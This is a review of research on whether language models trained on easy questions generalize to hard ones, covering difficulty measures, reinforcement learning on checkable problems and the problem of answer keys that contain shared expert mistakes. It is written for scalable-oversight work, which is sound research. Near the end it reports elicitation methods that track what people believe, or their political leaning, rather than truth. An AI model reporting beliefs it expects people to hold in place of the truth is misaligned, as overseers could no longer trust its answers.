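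For the language tasks, the researchers defined a question's difficulty by the smallest model that could reliably answer it. They kept the number of training examples the same and used only correct labels. Accuracy generally rose as they allowed harder examples into the training set, so training only on easy examples reduced accuracy even without labelling errors. Large models trained on easy examples still often did well.

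The researchers also asked GPT-4 which of two questions was easier and ranked the questions by its answers. Training on easy questions looked much better under this ranking. They warned that errors in the ranking might explain this. If the ranking were random, the "easy" set would contain as many hard questions as the "hard" set, and training on it would work just as well. A poor measure of difficulty can therefore make easy-to-hard generalization look successful.

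### Difficulty measured by thousands of models

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, tried to measure difficulty more reliably. They collected the answers of more than 4,000 language models to each of six sets of questions and fitted a formula from educational testing:

probability of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

Here θ is the model's ability and β is the question's difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and one whose ability is 2 units higher has an 88% chance. The researchers sorted each set into ten groups by difficulty, trained seven models on one group at a time, and tested them on the other nine.

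Training helped most on groups of questions similar in difficulty to the training group. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, models trained on the easiest group did well on the next few groups but got worse quickly from about the middle of the difficulty range. When the training and test groups were far apart in difficulty, accuracy sometimes fell below that of the untrained model. Training on hard questions didn't reliably help with easy ones either.

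Difficulty for models again had little to do with difficulty for people. Questions at each level of human difficulty were spread roughly evenly across the ten groups of model difficulty. Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B both failed a third-grade question about what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is moving, but both correctly answered a postgraduate question about depositing thin films, which was in the easiest group for models.

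Kordi and colleagues think earlier studies overestimated easy-to-hard generalization partly because their "easy" sets contained questions that were hard for models. This is plausible, but Hase and colleagues also recovered most of the gap with their model-based measure, so it can't be the whole explanation.

The two studies also made different comparisons, since Kordi and colleagues measured improvement over the untrained model rather than the share of the gap that easy training recovered. On ARC, training on one group almost never helped with another, perhaps because the models had little left to gain. Some of the losses may also come from the training method. When the researchers trained models on the solutions supplied with one mathematics dataset, every model got much worse, so they used solutions written by models instead.

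The human measures matter more for oversight because developers need to know which questions people can label. The weak correlation is partly good news because, if it holds more widely, people will be able to label many questions that models find hard, and developers can train on those too.

### Reasoning models and checkable problems

More recent work mostly uses reinforcement learning, in which a program checks the model's final answer and rewards the model if the answer is right. Easy problems have an extra use here, because a model that never solves a problem gets no reward to learn from.

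On a controlled task, *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) found that models trained on simpler problems could solve longer ones they had never seen. Models trained without the simple problems did not generalize at all. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) also found that training on short versions of a procedure helped with longer versions, for every method except ordinary training on worked answers. But when the researchers presented the same procedure in a different form, the benefit was close to zero or negative.

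Other experiments were less encouraging. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) trained a separate model on each of five difficulty levels. The models trained on hard problems could also solve easy ones, but those trained on easy problems failed on harder ones. *POPE* (2026) trained a model on 256 hard problems, with or without 256 easy ones. The model given both improved faster at first but eventually solved fewer hard problems than the one trained on hard problems alone.

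The results may differ because "harder" can mean a larger version of the same problem or a problem that needs another method. Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested these separately in *OMEGA*, using mathematics problems generated from templates. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, on the two lowest levels of each template. Its accuracy rose by 53 percentage points on harder logic puzzles of the same kind, but by only 8 on harder geometry problems. Training usually helped little when a problem combined two skills the model had learned separately, and accuracy mostly stayed near zero when a problem needed a new strategy.

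Training on easier cases of a problem doesn't always teach a model a method that works on larger ones. When a model had to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, its accuracy at level 5 stayed at 3%, whether the researchers trained it on levels 1–2 or levels 1–4. A more capable model might do much better.

Reward models may generalize from easy problems to hard ones better than models that produce answers. Kordi and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Zhiqing Sun and others in which reward models trained on easy problems could judge answers to harder ones, while models trained to answer the easy problems did not necessarily solve harder ones. This matters for oversight because people could then use a reward model to train another model on problems they can't label.

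### Changing one kind of difficulty at a time

None of these experiments varies computation, horizon length and ease of checking separately. The template problems come closest, because within one template the method and the program that checks the answer stay the same while the amount of work increases. But larger problems usually also need more dependent steps, so the experiments don't show whether a model fails because of the total work or because it loses track of the steps. *DART* (2026) makes puzzles harder in two different ways, by making them larger or by giving less information.

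In *Learning from Less*, Bauer, Walshe and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on generated problems about counting, graphs and positions in space. Training on easy problems helped with harder ones, but training on a mix of difficulties achieved the same results with as little as a fifth of the examples. They warn that several properties changed together between the easy and mixed sets, so no single property explains the difference.

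Their measure of difficulty was also unstable near the boundaries. Ten models each answered every problem once, and a problem counted as easy if at least 67% of them solved it. A problem that seven models solved was therefore easy, and one that six solved was medium. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) points out that a problem can cross such a threshold when researchers sample the answers again, even if the model hasn't changed.

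The graph problems could provide a better test of checkability. In some, the solver must find a round trip, which is easy to check. In others, the solver must find the largest set of points with no connections between them, and it is hard to confirm that no larger set exists. Researchers could train a model only on the first kind and test it on problems of the second kind that take about as much work to solve. For small graphs, a computer could still find the right answers by trying every possibility.

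No similar design exists here for delayed results. All these experiments score an answer as soon as the model gives it.

### The selection problem

Researchers can test easy-to-hard generalization only on questions with known answers. Hase and colleagues say they couldn't have labelled all of their questions themselves, but other people could, so at most the hard questions required expertise that the researchers lacked. Such a test can't include questions that all the experts get wrong, because nobody could write a correct answer key.

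A test measures the wrong thing if its answer key contains mistakes that all the experts share. Suppose such a mistake makes the key wrong on 20 of 100 questions. A model that answers every question correctly scores 80%, while a model that copies the experts scores 100%.

Training on easy tasks doesn't favour a model that reports the truth over one that reports what people believe, because the two agree on every question that people label correctly. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested whether models pick up on something other than the truth. In one method, they trained a simple classifier on easy statements about which number is larger, then used it to judge harder material. Other methods used no correct labels.

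Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy when the prompt said that a character agreed with one of two mathematics solutions, chosen at random. In a test of whether political statements were true, nearly all the methods, including the one trained on easy statements, tracked political leaning more closely than truth. The methods also assigned about as much confidence to political value judgements as to mathematics. These tests used Llama 3.1 models that gave a verdict without reasoning first, so other models may do better. But Canavan and colleagues warn that developers might not notice such failures on real tasks.

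Researchers can avoid the selection problem when the right answer doesn't depend on anyone's judgement. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a task on which people's labels were perfectly consistent but only 60% accurate. The correct answers were available, so the researchers could show that a model trained without human labels reached 80% accuracy. In a similar test, researchers could train a model on the cases people get right and measure its accuracy on those they get wrong.

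Bowkis and colleagues also suggest a form of sandwiching that uses fuzzy tasks experts can judge but laypeople can't. The answer key would still contain any mistake the experts share, because it comes from their judgments. Expert opinion may be the only answer key for whether an experiment on one model is relevant to another.
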